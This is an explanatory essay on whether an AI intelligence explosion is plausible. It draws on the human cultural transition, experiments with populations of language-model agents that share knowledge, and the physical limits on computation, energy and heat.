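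Schooling appears to improve particular skills more than general ability. In 2015 Magnus Carlsson and colleagues estimated its effect using the nearly random dates on which 18-year-old Swedish men took tests for military service. An extra 180 days of school raised scores on vocabulary and technical knowledge by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but did not raise scores on logic or spatial reasoning. Ritchie and other colleagues reached a similar conclusion the same year from about 1,000 Scots who took intelligence tests at 11 and again at about 70. More education was associated with better scores on some of the tests, but the pattern did not fit a rise in the general ability behind all of them.

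Learning to read has a large but specific effect. In 1979 José Morais and colleagues asked Portuguese adults to add or remove the first sound of made-up words. Those who had never learned to read got about a fifth of the answers right, while people from similar backgrounds who had learned as adults got nearly three-quarters. In 2010 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned the brains of 63 adults and found that literacy strengthened responses to writing and to spoken language, even in people who had learned to read late.

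These studies could not fully separate reading from everything else that happens at school. In work published in 1981, the psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole separated reading from schooling by studying the Vai people of Liberia, many of whom learn a local script at home. Vai readers who had not been to school did better at tasks close to their use of the script, such as explaining a game in a letter, but showed no broad advantage in reasoning.

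Extra schooling may change the brain less than learning to read does. In 1972 Britain raised the school-leaving age from 15 to 16. More than 40 years later, Nicholas Judd and Rogier Kievit compared brain scans of thousands of people born just before and just after the cut-off for the extra year, and found no lasting effect on brain structure. However, one more year is a small change for teenagers who could already read, and any effect could have faded before the scans were taken.

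Training one mental ability can improve it greatly without improving others. In a 1980 study by Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon, a student practised repeating strings of digits for more than 230 hours and raised his limit from 7 digits to 79. He was a keen runner and had learned to group the digits into running times, such as 3:49 for a mile. When the researchers switched to letters, his limit fell back to about six. In 2019, Giovanni Sala and colleagues reviewed many kinds of cognitive training, including working-memory exercises, music and chess. People improved at tasks like the ones they had practised, but in studies with proper control groups the benefit to unrelated abilities was about zero.

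People upgrade themselves, but mostly one skill or method at a time. Reading is unusually valuable because it helps with so much later learning, mainly by giving people access to what others have written. Poor transfer between skills is a weakness that a better learner might not share. This is some evidence that learners could improve on the human brain, but it doesn't show by how many orders of magnitude.

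### Differences between people

Some people are much better at science than others, although they have similar brains and similar amounts of time to learn. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* asked why software couldn't surpass Einstein in whatever way he surpassed the average person, given that his brain used no more computation. Brain scans partly support that premise. In 2019, Gideon Nave and colleagues found that brain volume correlated at about 0.19 with test scores among more than 13,000 people in Britain, so it accounts for only about 4% of the variation in scores.

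The opposing idea in that exchange is that people differ because everyone carries harmful mutations, some more than others. Einstein would have had fewer than most, and a brain with none might be close to the limit of the design. The commenter replied that helpful mutations might still be spreading through the population, or that variants that help thinking might do harm elsewhere.

Even if the harmful-mutation idea is right, the most intelligent living people could be far below that limit. The physicist Stephen Hsu has made a similar argument based on the large number of genes involved. Suppose that 1,000 places in the genome affect intelligence, that each is equally likely to hold a good or a bad variant, and that every good variant adds the same amount. The average person would have 500 good variants, with a standard deviation of about 16. The highest count among eight billion people would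 be about 600, which leaves 400 places where a good variant could replace a bad one.

Simply adding up the effects of individual genes would almost certainly stop working long before an IQ of 1,000, since genes that help separately may not help together. IQ scores also only rank people against each other, so they can't be converted into effective compute. The commenter also asked whether 1,000 Einsteins would contribute more to science than 10,000 average scientists. Nobody has measured this, though an answer would give a rough estimate of how many average minds it takes to match a better one.

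## Does the human case carry over to designed systems?

People became far more powerful than other animals very quickly by the standards of evolution. Life is roughly four billion years old, and the earliest clear evidence that toolmakers were building on their predecessors' work is about 600,000 years old. If the history of life took one year, those 600,000 years would be the last 79 minutes. Many people who expect an intelligence explosion treat this as a precedent. Their argument has three steps:

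1. For almost all of that history, natural selection was the main process that accumulated useful designs, and it was slow.
2. In humans, the faster process of culture took over much of this work, and human power rose abruptly.
3. Human researchers now improve AI. If AI systems take over this work and do it much faster, their power could rise abruptly too.

The human change was abrupt only compared with natural selection. It took thousands of generations, and nobody living through it would have noticed. Change in machines would be measured against the pace of human research, so an abrupt change might take months or a few years. Step 3 also follows only if machines have whatever made the human change abrupt, and people disagree about what that was.

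### A change in the process of improvement

A simpler version of the analogy leaves culture out. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and is organized in much the same way, yet only humans build cities. Perhaps a modest increase in intelligence brings an enormous increase in power once intelligence passes some threshold. If so, AI models might also pass it as they grow.

In *Refining the Evolutionary Analogy to AI*, the LessWrong user berglund (2020) argued that anthropology does not support this version. The evidence suggests that people got from the savannah to civilisation because cultural evolution took over from biological evolution, not merely because individuals became cleverer. The analogy therefore holds for AI only if AI goes through a similar change in how it gains abilities. berglund suggested that this change could be recursive self-improvement, in which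 an agent repeatedly improves its own source code, or very fast social and technical coordination among AI systems.

Neither candidate clearly qualifies. Culture was a new mechanism because it preserved what individuals learned and let good ideas spread among people already alive. AI research already works this way, since researchers can copy each other's code the day it appears. AIs that did the same research faster would speed up an existing mechanism, much as the printing press did.

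Self-redesign looks more like a new mechanism, because people have never been able to rewrite the brain through culture. Engineers already rewrite the learning machinery of AI systems with every generation of models, so the new element would be that the system being revised also does the revising. People never had this feedback loop, so we can't use human history to estimate how much each round of it would add. A forecaster who expects a jump for this reason would learn more from studying the loop than from studying human origins, and berglund likewise thought that the analogy predicts less if the jump depends on a specific new mechanism.

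### What natural selection favoured

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a different explanation for the human jump. Natural selection hardly favoured skill at making technology, doing science or accumulating culture in chimpanzees, because these skills did little to help them leave more descendants. Fairly simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at culture, but selection did not favour those changes. Once selection in our own ancestors began to favour cultural skills, progress was fast because many easy improvements were still available.

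AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness all the time. If a simple change makes a model much more useful, they will probably adopt it soon after it becomes possible, so a large stock of easy gains is unlikely to build up. Christiano therefore expects progress to be continuous, though still very fast by ordinary standards.

Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, defended this argument with the example of a physics student who takes up abstract algebra late and learns it unusually quickly. The student's ability in algebra would jump sharply, but only because the student had been working on something else. The student's progress in physics might have been steady throughout.

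Richard Ngo examined Christiano's argument in 2020 and found that it requires two claims to be true. The first is that there are simple changes that would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. The second is that people will continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to their AIs. Ngo put the probability of the first at about 50% and the second at 30%, which gives 15% for both if they are independent. Even so, Ngo became only slightly more inclined to expect a sudden jump, partly because it was unclear whether these claims captured what mattered.

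Ngo gave a 40% chance that culture isn't useful to an animal until it has other skills. If each learner copies a practice correctly 90% of the time, the first failure comes, on average, at the tenth learner in the chain. At 95%, it comes at the twentieth. This small improvement in copying doubles how long a practice lasts, so culture might become useful quite suddenly even if evolution had favoured it all along. One commenter objected that some skills are easier to copy than others. An animal whose copying improved gradually might learn to catch a fish long before it could learn to build a house, and its culture would then grow gradually too.

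Ngo gave a slightly higher chance, 45%, to the idea that selection did not favor culture because it acts mainly on individuals. Language is no use to the first speaker if nobody else understands it, and listeners need some protection against lies. This explanation fits Christiano's argument best. Ngo gave the remaining 15% to the possibility that cultural skills are complicated and hard to evolve.

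The question about developers matters more for forecasting. Ngo thought researchers might spend long periods looking in the wrong direction while easy gains accumulated unnoticed. This happened with the architecture of language models. Today's much larger research effort probably leaves fewer simple improvements undiscovered. If many do remain, a self-upgrading system that searched more widely than people do could find them quickly, and the resulting jump would not depend on AI models resembling chimpanzees.

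### Learning that died with the learner

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that the human jump came from passing on much more of what each generation learns. Animals learn throughout their lives, but in Pope's account nearly all of that learning is lost when they die, and only genes reach the next generation. If a brain makes two small updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, there are about 1.2 billion learning steps for every step of natural selection. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

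These numbers illustrate the idea but don't measure the gain. Perreault compared ancient tools with animal bodies and found that cultural change was only about 50 times faster. One figure concerns information and the other physical proportions, so they don't directly conflict, but the gap suggests that counting learning steps greatly exaggerates progress.

Pope mainly argues that AI training has no such waste to fix. A training run keeps what the model learns, and developers do not delete the results of billions of learning steps before each small change to the design. Developers do use a lot of computation to test different designs, and Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent more on these experiments in 2024 than on its final training runs. But that is nowhere near a billionfold imbalance between learning and design changes. Pope concludes that the human jump is not evidence of a coming jump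 in AI.

Pope does not rule out very fast progress, since AIs might do AI research or seek out training data that gives them new abilities. But neither process would suddenly put to use learning that had been going to waste, so Pope expects a smaller relative jump than the one culture produced.

Jan Kulveit, who also works on AI safety, replied later that year that Pope's account of evolution was somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals already had ways to pass things on besides genes, since parents teach their young, young animals imitate adults, and beavers inherit dams. If preserving more of what animals learned was so valuable, it is odd that evolution didn't do it much sooner. A commenter answered that these channels carry far less information than speech, which is true but doesn't explain why speech took so long to appear.

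Kulveit suggested that the decisive event might have been when cultural practices began to spread by themselves. Suppose 1,000 people have a practice and each passes it on to an average of 0.95 new people before dying. After 100 rounds, about six people have it. If each passes it on to an average of 1.05 people instead, about 131,000 do. The threshold is one new person per carrier, which corresponds to *k* = 1 in the nuclear reactor. On this account, a small change in brains or social life could have started a second, much faster evolutionary search that found fire, trade and complex language.

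Evidence from living people cannot easily distinguish the two explanations. Human children learn far more from others than young chimpanzees do, but about ten thousand generations of life with culture have shaped them, so this ability could be a result of the change rather than its cause.

Kulveit concludes that we don't understand the human change well enough to say whether its cause applies to AI. This weakens confident arguments from the analogy on both sides. If the cause was a threshold in how well practices spread, a sudden change in AI would be somewhat more plausible, because a population of AI agents could cross a similar threshold without any one agent becoming much cleverer.

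Kulveit also questioned whether AI systems waste so little of what they learn. If someone explained a new idea to GPT-4 and then opened a new conversation, the model would no longer have access to the idea. In that respect, a conversation is like a short life whose lessons are lost at the end. Developers can preserve some of these lessons by letting agents save notes or by training later models on records of earlier work. Pope is right that training does not discard its results, but models do much of their problem-solving after training, and nobody has shown how much useful learning is lost at that stage.

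### Whether the transition can happen twice

Jacob Cannell, in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2*, accepts that humans went through something like an intelligence explosion but argues that it cannot be repeated. Before language, a brain could learn only from its own lifetime. Language let each new person learn from a store of experience that grew with the whole population. Cannell argues that this transition "only happens once" because there is no further level beyond being able to share knowledge. AI models learn from what people have written, so they join a transition already under way.

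Cannell supports this with a comparison to computers. A universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory, and no machine belongs to a higher class. But a 1980s home computer and a modern data centre are both universal, and the data centre can finish in a second what the home computer could not finish in a human lifetime. Similarly, two populations might both share knowledge while one does it vastly better, so there could still be another very large gain even if no further level exists.

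A commenter argued that many of Cannell's reasons why AI can't leap far ahead of humans would seem to imply that humans couldn't have leapt ahead of other animals, and asked what makes the two cases different. Cannell's best answer is the one-time transition, so the argument depends heavily on how complete that transition was.

Another commenter argued that it was far from complete. When a great engineer dies, most of their intuition and skill is lost because they couldn't put it into words. A machine could pass on everything by making a copy. In 2019 Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated that speech carries about 39 bits a second, regardless of language. At that rate, it would take about 3,000 years of nonstop talking to transmit the 470 gigabytes of the largest Qwen3 model. A 10-gigabit network connection could do it in about six minutes. Most of those bits may not be worth keeping,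 but the comparison gives a sense of how slowly people transmit information by speaking.

Cannell replied that people have already written down much of their most important knowledge. That is probably true of physics and less true of crafts and laboratory work. The Polar Inuit, for example, remembered their kayaks but could not rebuild them. Cannell also pointed out that the most energy-efficient future chips might store a model in analogue circuits that differ slightly from one chip to the next, which would make copying harder. But engineers could train a second chip to give the same outputs as the first, and Cannell largely agreed that the differences between chips would only make copying slower and more expensive.

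Other participants suggested changes that go beyond copying. A designer could add capacity to a mind that was nearly full, or reassign half of its visual system to mathematics. A system could also edit part of itself, test the new version in the running system, and keep whichever version did better. People can't do any of these things to a brain. The practical question is how much more intelligence such abilities could get from the same amount of computation. Whether they count as a new level is mostly a dispute about words.

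Copying by itself does not produce anything new. A thousand copies of an engineer can do a thousand times as much engineering, but they start with the same knowledge and blind spots. Human culture improved because people made different changes and others kept the good ones.

### Intelligence with and without culture

The philosopher Levy (2016) argues in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* that if culture explains most of human success, a machine with more raw intelligence than we have might achieve surprisingly little without culture. Many people fear that a machine with superhuman intelligence would automatically gain power over us. Levy traces this fear to the belief that intelligence explains human success, and rejects that belief on much the same evidence from stranded explorers that Boyd and colleagues use.

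Levy considers the objection that people need culture only because individual minds are slow and biased, and that a designer could remove those flaws. Levy answers that some flaws will stay. Even deciding where to have dinner involves an unlimited number of things that might be relevant, from the price to the weather, so any mind, however fast, needs shortcuts for ignoring most of them. Other flaws may be useful in a group. People are quick to defend their own theories and find fault with other people's, which makes them poor judges alone but good critics of each other. An AI without that bias might contribute less to a scientific argument.

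This is a reasonable argument against a machine that starts from nothing, but nobody is building such a machine, and language models begin with an enormous amount of human culture in their training data. Levy allows for this possibility and sees no obstacle in principle to AIs having a culture of their own. They might even improve how culture accumulates, for example by adjusting which innovations spread or by simulating cultural changes before trying them. Levy calls the result a cultural ratchet, which would work alongside the familiar loop of machines designing cleverer machines.

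Levy still expects people to matter, because groups reason better when their members think differently. AIs would therefore have a reason to keep humans around and flourishing, as a source of different ideas. This is the weakest step in the argument, because AIs might get different ideas more easily from other AIs, and human ideas would become less valuable as AIs moved further ahead. Levy concedes that AIs may be able to simulate diversity, and doesn't present the argument as decisive.

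Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), researchers on Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, argue more broadly in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that earlier intelligence explosions were all social and that the next one will be too. In their account, primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language let knowledge accumulate, and writing, law and bureaucracy coordinated people over longer periods than any individual could manage. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not need to understand the economy they served. The researchers expect the next explosion to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, and they think developers should put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves.

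Social life doesn't fully explain the growth of human intelligence. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Our ancestors' brains also tripled in size while culture was developing, so human intelligence grew partly through better individual brains. Even if every past intelligence explosion had been social, that might only show that people had no way to redesign a brain. Designed systems could improve both through social learning and through changes to the individual system.

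Evans and colleagues also offer evidence from inside individual models. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out their reasoning before they answer, produce something like a debate between different points of view. When researchers encouraged this behaviour, the models became more accurate on hard problems. Training that rewarded only correct answers also made models more conversational. These findings support the idea that argument improves reasoning. But because one model produced both sides of each debate, they also suggest that a single designed system can do alone some of what people need a group to do.

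### Where the limits go in a population of minds

A population of AIs would escape some limits on individuals. It could work on many problems at once and hold more knowledge than any member, and its knowledge would survive the loss of any one of them. But some of the difficulty would move from thinking to coordination. A group of 10 agents has 45 pairs that might need to exchange information, and a group of 1,000 has 499,500. A hierarchy cuts the number of connections, but details get lost in the summaries passed up and down it. Good raised the same organisational problem about very large brains.

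Lack of diversity is another possible constraint. Suppose 101 advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they are copies of one model and all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time, and adding more copies doesn't help. Cannell expects AI populations to consist of many instances of a few minds because training is expensive, so shared mistakes could be a problem for them.

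These are practical limits, since better organisation or deliberate variety could ease them. AIs also have advantages that human groups lack, such as being able to read each other's complete records. Experiments could therefore partly settle whether a social route removes more limits than it adds.

### Machines that pass things on

Several recent experiments have looked for cumulative culture among machines. *Language and Experience* (2025) tested whether artificial learners could build up knowledge through language alone. In each of ten games, a player wrote a message for the next player, who learned from it, played and wrote another message, for ten generations. Performance rose over the generations in every game that the first player had not already mastered, but in two games some later players did worse than earlier ones. In one of those two, a message had room for only one of two good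 strategies, which could steer later players away from the other. Each player had only one teacher, so it could not learn from anyone else what that teacher left out.

*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, gave agents much more freedom. Language-model agents lived on a grid where they had to find food, could reproduce and eventually died. They could also write texts that other agents could read and change, and these texts stayed on the grid after their writers died. A separate AI that observed the population without interfering found cooperative norms, a division of labour, attempts at government and branching families of texts that built on earlier ones.

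A branching family of texts shows that agents reused each other's work, but not that the later versions were more useful. The agents had also learned from human writing, which contains many examples of rules and governments, so they may have been reproducing human culture more than developing their own.

Machines can come close to writing culture directly into learners' brains, which people cannot do with their children. *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (2025) describes a loop in which a mixed group of models proposes solutions to problems and stores only those that every peer judges correct. The models then train on the stored solutions, so each new round starts with changed models as well as a larger library. This produced cumulative gains on four reasoning benchmarks. Checking accuracy was one of the main influences on whether gains continued, which makes sense because a wrong solution that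 passed the check would end up inside every model that trained on it.

### Whether sharing beats working alone

Sharing is an advantage only if a group does better than the same agents would separately. Pal, Wang and Buehler tested this in SwarmWorld, a simulated world where hundreds of initially identical language-model agents build things. *SwarmWorld* (2026), a glossary entry from the technology research institute Envisioning, explains that the simulator tests the finished artefacts against new disturbances after the agents have gone. The artefacts therefore have to work by themselves, whatever the agents believed about them.

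The agents became explorers, builders, caretakers and coordinators without being assigned those roles. They learned about technologies mostly by coming across them in the world, not by talking, and could run control programs that others had written. Societies that shared a world developed a wider and more resilient range of technologies than isolated agents, even when compared with the best of many isolated attempts. However, isolated search remained competitive at producing the single strongest artefact. Downes (2026), an education researcher discussing the study, quotes its conclusion that the results support "a bounded form of swarm advantage".

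Many separate searches might do nearly as well as a society if progress in self-upgrading systems depends on finding one much better learning algorithm. But a society has the advantage if progress depends on maintaining thousands of tools, data sets and tests that work together, as Hanson would expect.

*Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) reports a clearer win for a group on a real research problem. Agents searched for better versions of an exotic quantum material. Swarms beat isolated agents with the same instructions, quota and tools, because they searched more widely, combined ideas and built on each other's findings. Each campaign had only two isolated agents for comparison, so some of the advantage may have come from making more attempts. The best scores also depended heavily on which model the agents used:

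| Agents in the swarm | Best score with model 1 | Best score with model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.06 | 16.29 |
| 18 | 10.56 | 15.62 |
| 48 | 10.76 | 16.05 |

With model 1, adding agents beyond 18 brought little further benefit. With model 2, extra agents made no clear difference, and five agents did better than 48 with model 1. On this problem, a few stronger agents outperformed many weaker ones, but one campaign of each kind is too few to show how general that is.

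*From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) reports the strictest test. It compares social populations with independent learners that used the same number of tokens, counting every token processed during learning. Each agent worked for its own reward and could either improve its methods privately or copy a peer.

In a simple version, ten agents repeatedly chose among 25 options with different average payoffs. A hand-written rule for deciding when to copy did better than independent learning, so the peers' information was useful. Three language models gained no clear advantage from it, and they earned 30–52% less per token than independent learners did. They often copied good options. For one model, GPT-OSS-20B, in 93% of comparable cases the copied option was better than anything the agent had found alone. But once agents saw a good option they stopped looking for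 better ones, and some used so many tokens deciding whom to copy that they ran out before acting. Forcing agents to explore fixed the first problem and reserving tokens for acting fixed the second, but neither gave them a reliable advantage over independent learners.

In a second experiment, populations of five agents wrote and revised skill files, which are instructions that an agent reads before a task. Over 49 rounds, they could also copy and revise each other's files. The tasks required answers that met several conditions at once, such as a set length and format. At equal cost, agents that could copy scored 0.14 percentage points higher than independent learners with one model and 0.98 points higher with the other, but both differences were small enough to be chance. Copying did help one model improve sooner and let the other use about a third fewer tokens.

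The ratchet did operate in these populations. By the end, 83% of one model's skill files and 57% of the other's had been revised by one agent, copied by another and then revised again. But the variety of ideas fell sharply. With GPT-OSS-120B, all five agents' final files typically descended from a single early revision, while independent learners kept nearly five separate lines. With GLM-5.3-Flash, about two lines survived, compared with five among independent learners.

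This is the problem Boyd and colleagues describe, in which imitation spreads until the population is no better off than before. But it is avoidable. When the researchers made GLM agents spread four observations across the run, the agents finished about three points above independent learners, probably because their peers had had time to produce something worth copying. All the agents also practised on the same 100 examples, so they had less to learn from each other than specialists would. They were not working as a team either, whereas Jha and colleagues note that OpenAI coordinated roughly 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

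If the way agents share is the bottleneck, a self-upgrading population could try to improve that as well. *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026) used a language model to search for better rules for how members of a group pass on discoveries. Each of five separate searches found a set of rules that beat every standard set. After 150 steps of an innovation game, the average lead over the best standard set was 33%. After 300 steps, twice the period the search had optimised for, it was 32%. The lead lasted but did not grow, so a population that relied on this method would have to keep finding better rules to pull further ahead.

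## How far away are the limits set by physics?

However well a population of AIs shares its discoveries, it has to run on machines that use energy, take up space and give off heat, so physics sets hard limits on how much computation it can do. Forethought estimates that effective compute could grow by about 24 orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth, and by about 33 using the whole output of the Sun. More recent figures for software lower these totals to about 20 and 29, which still leaves room for enormous growth. It is much less clear how much more intelligent that growth would make AIs.

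### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases information. As Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the basic laws of physics never turn two different states into the same state, so information cannot simply disappear. When a computer resets a bit without recording its old value, that information passes into the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. The minimum is

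energy per erased bit = *k* × *T* × ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree, and *T* is the temperature above absolute zero. At 300 degrees, a warm room, this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule, the energy a one-watt device uses in a second, therefore pays for roughly 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.

Ordinary logic routinely erases bits. An AND gate gives a 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. If it gives a 0, any of three input pairs could have produced it, and the output doesn't show which. Forethought assumes about ten erasures for an operation on two 8-bit numbers, because 16 bits go in, only 8 come out, and the steps in between lose a few more. The limit is then 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips perform about 10¹³, so the limit is three million times higher, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

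The allowance of ten erasures per operation is a rough guess. If each operation needed a hundred, there would be one order of magnitude less room for improvement. Cooling the computer lowers the minimum energy in proportion to the temperature, but on Earth even a perfect refrigerator would use as much energy as the colder chip saved.

### The nearer ceiling for present chips

Nearly all chips use a transistor technology called CMOS, which will probably stop improving long before it reaches Landauer's limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated CMOS's limit by adding up the energy it takes to switch the transistors and to charge the wires between them. A transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum to hold a bit reliably, because random heat would otherwise flip it. Each 4-bit operation switches somewhere between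 30 and 3,000 transistors. The wires are hard to improve, since the charge that a given length of wire needs has hardly fallen in over a decade.

Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, which they convert to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ sixteen-bit operations. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip at the time, performed 1.4 × 10¹², so there was room for about a 200-fold improvement. The estimate is uncertain by roughly a factor of five either way, so the range is 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

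Chips from 2026 fit both estimates. NVIDIA lists the computing power of a 100-megawatt data centre filled with its Vera Rubin systems. Dividing by 10⁸ watts gives operations per joule:

| Precision | Vera Rubin, operations per joule | CMOS ceiling | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | about 340-fold |
| 16-bit | 1.6 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | about 180-fold |

At 8-bit precision the figure is 7 × 10¹², which is 6.6 orders of magnitude below Landauer's limit. The 16-bit figure looks hardly better than the H100's, but this comparison understates the newer chips' relative efficiency. The Rubin figure is based on the power of a whole site, about 2,500 watts per chip, while the H100 figure counts only the 700 watts the chip itself draws.

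According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the energy efficiency of AI hardware has been improving by roughly 40% a year. At that pace, a 200-fold gain would take about 16 years, and a gain of 6.5 orders of magnitude would take about 44 years.

The CMOS ceiling is a practical limit because it applies to only one way of building computers. Ho and colleagues leave out optical and analogue chips, carbon nanotubes and designs that calculate inside memory. They also leave out reversible computing, which could get past Landauer's limit as well.

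### What reversible computing would change

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) recounts how Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any program can run without such operations. The computer keeps a record of every step, copies out the answer, and then runs the steps backwards to clear the record. Its logic gates also have to preserve information. One such gate takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and because the gate also outputs those two bits, no information is lost.

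Reversible circuits could save energy long before chips get near Landauer's limit. An ordinary circuit charges a wire and then dumps the charge as heat, which uses about a million times the minimum energy. As Thornton (2026) explains in *RENESIS*, a reversible circuit can return most of this charge to the power supply if the voltage changes slowly. Making the change ten times slower cuts the loss to about a tenth, but it would then take about ten times as many circuits to do the same work in the same time. The saving is also limited because transistors leak a little current for as long as they are on. Thornton therefore expects these circuits to suit repetitive calculations, including the arithmetic in AI accelerators, more than general-purpose processors.

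Reversible hardware is at a very early stage. An experimental chip called Ice River, from the London startup Vaire Computing, cut power use by about 30%, according to TechRadar's *More like a pendulum than a hammer*. FirstPrinciples, a science publisher, cites theoretical estimates that reversible chips could be up to 4,000 times as efficient as ordinary ones. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), however, Wolpert reports that statistical physicists regard logically reversible computing as a non-starter.

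A computer that lost no energy would be impossible to build in practice. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli imagined one made of frictionless billiard balls, whose collisions would carry out the logic. Bennett calculated that even if the balls were aimed perfectly, the faint gravitational pull of turbulence in nearby stars would randomise their paths within a few hundred collisions. Correcting those errors means discarding information, which loses at least the minimum energy set by Landauer's principle.

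### Speed, memory and heat

Quantum mechanics limits how fast matter can change from one distinguishable state to another. In 1962 Hans Bremermann estimated the maximum rate by dividing an object's total energy by Planck's constant. Earley's *Engines of Parsimony* (2020) gives the result as 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ changes per second for each kilogram. Lloyd notes that critics objected to Bremermann's reading of the uncertainty principle. But a later theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin gives a limit only four times as high, 5.4 × 10⁵⁰.

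To reach that speed, a computer would have to turn all of its mass into usable energy. Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram, one-litre "ultimate laptop" that did this would be a plasma at nearly 600 million degrees and hold about 2 × 10³¹ bits. Removing its errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power output of the Sun.

Lloyd also considered a cooler computer made of ordinary matter, with one bit on each atomic nucleus. A kilogram would hold about 10²⁵ bits, enough for more than two trillion copies of the largest Qwen3 model, and could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the computer would give off about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than 150 times the power of the sunlight that reaches Earth. It would overheat long before it reached the quantum limit on speed or ran out of memory.

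Heat becomes a bigger problem as a computer grows, because it can leave only through the surface. Earley worked out how this limits a sphere full of computing machinery. If an ordinary computer becomes ten times as wide, its volume grows 1,000-fold but its surface only 100-fold, so it can do only 100 times as much computing and most of the interior has to stay idle. A reversible computer gives off less heat when it runs more slowly, so making it ten times as wide could let it do about 316 times as much computing as before.

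### Distance

Light travels only about 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of an H100, and no signal can go further. Larger machines therefore spend more of their time waiting for signals, unless their parts can work separately. Brains have the same problem, with much slower signals. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, signals take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's.

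A mind spread over a large machine could be limited first by heat or by distance, depending on how fast it runs. Suppose it works at a roughly human pace, and all its parts need to exchange results every tenth of a second. Light travels 30,000 kilometres in that time, and no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart. Such a mind could span the planet, so heat and energy would limit it first. If it ran a thousand times faster, light would cover only 30 kilometres per exchange, and delays would limit it once the machine was wider than that.

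*Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) mentions the extreme case of a computer built around a star. If it were as wide as Earth's orbit, a signal would take about 17 minutes to cross it. It could support a vast number of separate minds, but a single mind that used all of it would think extremely slowly. Spreading a computer out therefore suits many minds better than one large one.

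### Energy from sunlight

In early 2025 Forethought estimated that AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could perhaps grow 100-fold, to 10–30%. Solar power on Earth could raise the total energy people capture about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would give AI about 300,000 times as much power, or about 5 orders of magnitude more. AI's power use has grown since the estimate, so the remaining room for growth is already slightly smaller.

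People now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and 3,000 times as much would be around a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet. Crops, forests and the climate also depend on that light, and Forethought sets aside whether anyone would allow such a project. Solar collectors in space could capture roughly a billion times more. These figures don't account for how quickly anyone could build the power stations and factories.

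### Adding up the room

The gains from better software, more efficient chips and more energy multiply, so their orders of magnitude add. Forethought's totals use 13 orders of magnitude for software, the midpoint of an early range of 9 to 17. The revised column below uses 9, the midpoint of the range of 6 to 12 for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations.

| Source of improvement | Published, orders of magnitude | Revised, orders of magnitude |
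|---|---|---|
| Software | 13 | 9 |
| Chips, up to Landauer's limit | 6 | 6 |
| Energy captured on Earth | 5 | 5 |
| **Total on Earth** | **24** | **20** |
| The rest of the Sun's output | 9 | 9 |
| **Total with the whole Sun** | **33** | **29** |

If GPT-6 Astra is the starting point instead, the revised totals are 21 and 30. If chips never get beyond CMOS, they contribute only about 2 orders of magnitude, and the revised total on Earth falls to 16. Reversible computing could raise all of these figures. If every three orders of magnitude kept producing a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, a total of 20 would allow nearly seven more.

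The software part could go quickly. A sixfold gain each year is log₁₀ 6 ≈ 0.78 orders of magnitude, so

13 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 17 years,

and the revised 9 orders of magnitude would take about 12. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects several lower estimates of the yearly gain, around threefold to fourfold. At threefold, the same progress would take about 27 and 19 years. All four figures assume a steady pace. An intelligence explosion would shorten them, and diminishing returns would lengthen them. But even without an explosion, software could come close to its limits within a few decades if recent progress continued.

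### Whether the brain is already near the limit

Yudkowsky claims that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows, and takes this as a sign that much better minds are possible. Cannell disagrees, estimating in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* that the brain performs about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, or 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. A millionfold improvement would leave 10⁻¹⁹ joules per operation, which by Ho and colleagues' figures is enough to handle only a few bits reliably. Cannell thinks a synapse does much more than that, because it multiplies an incoming signal by the strength of the connection. Sending signals also takes energy, about four-fifths of what the human cortex uses.

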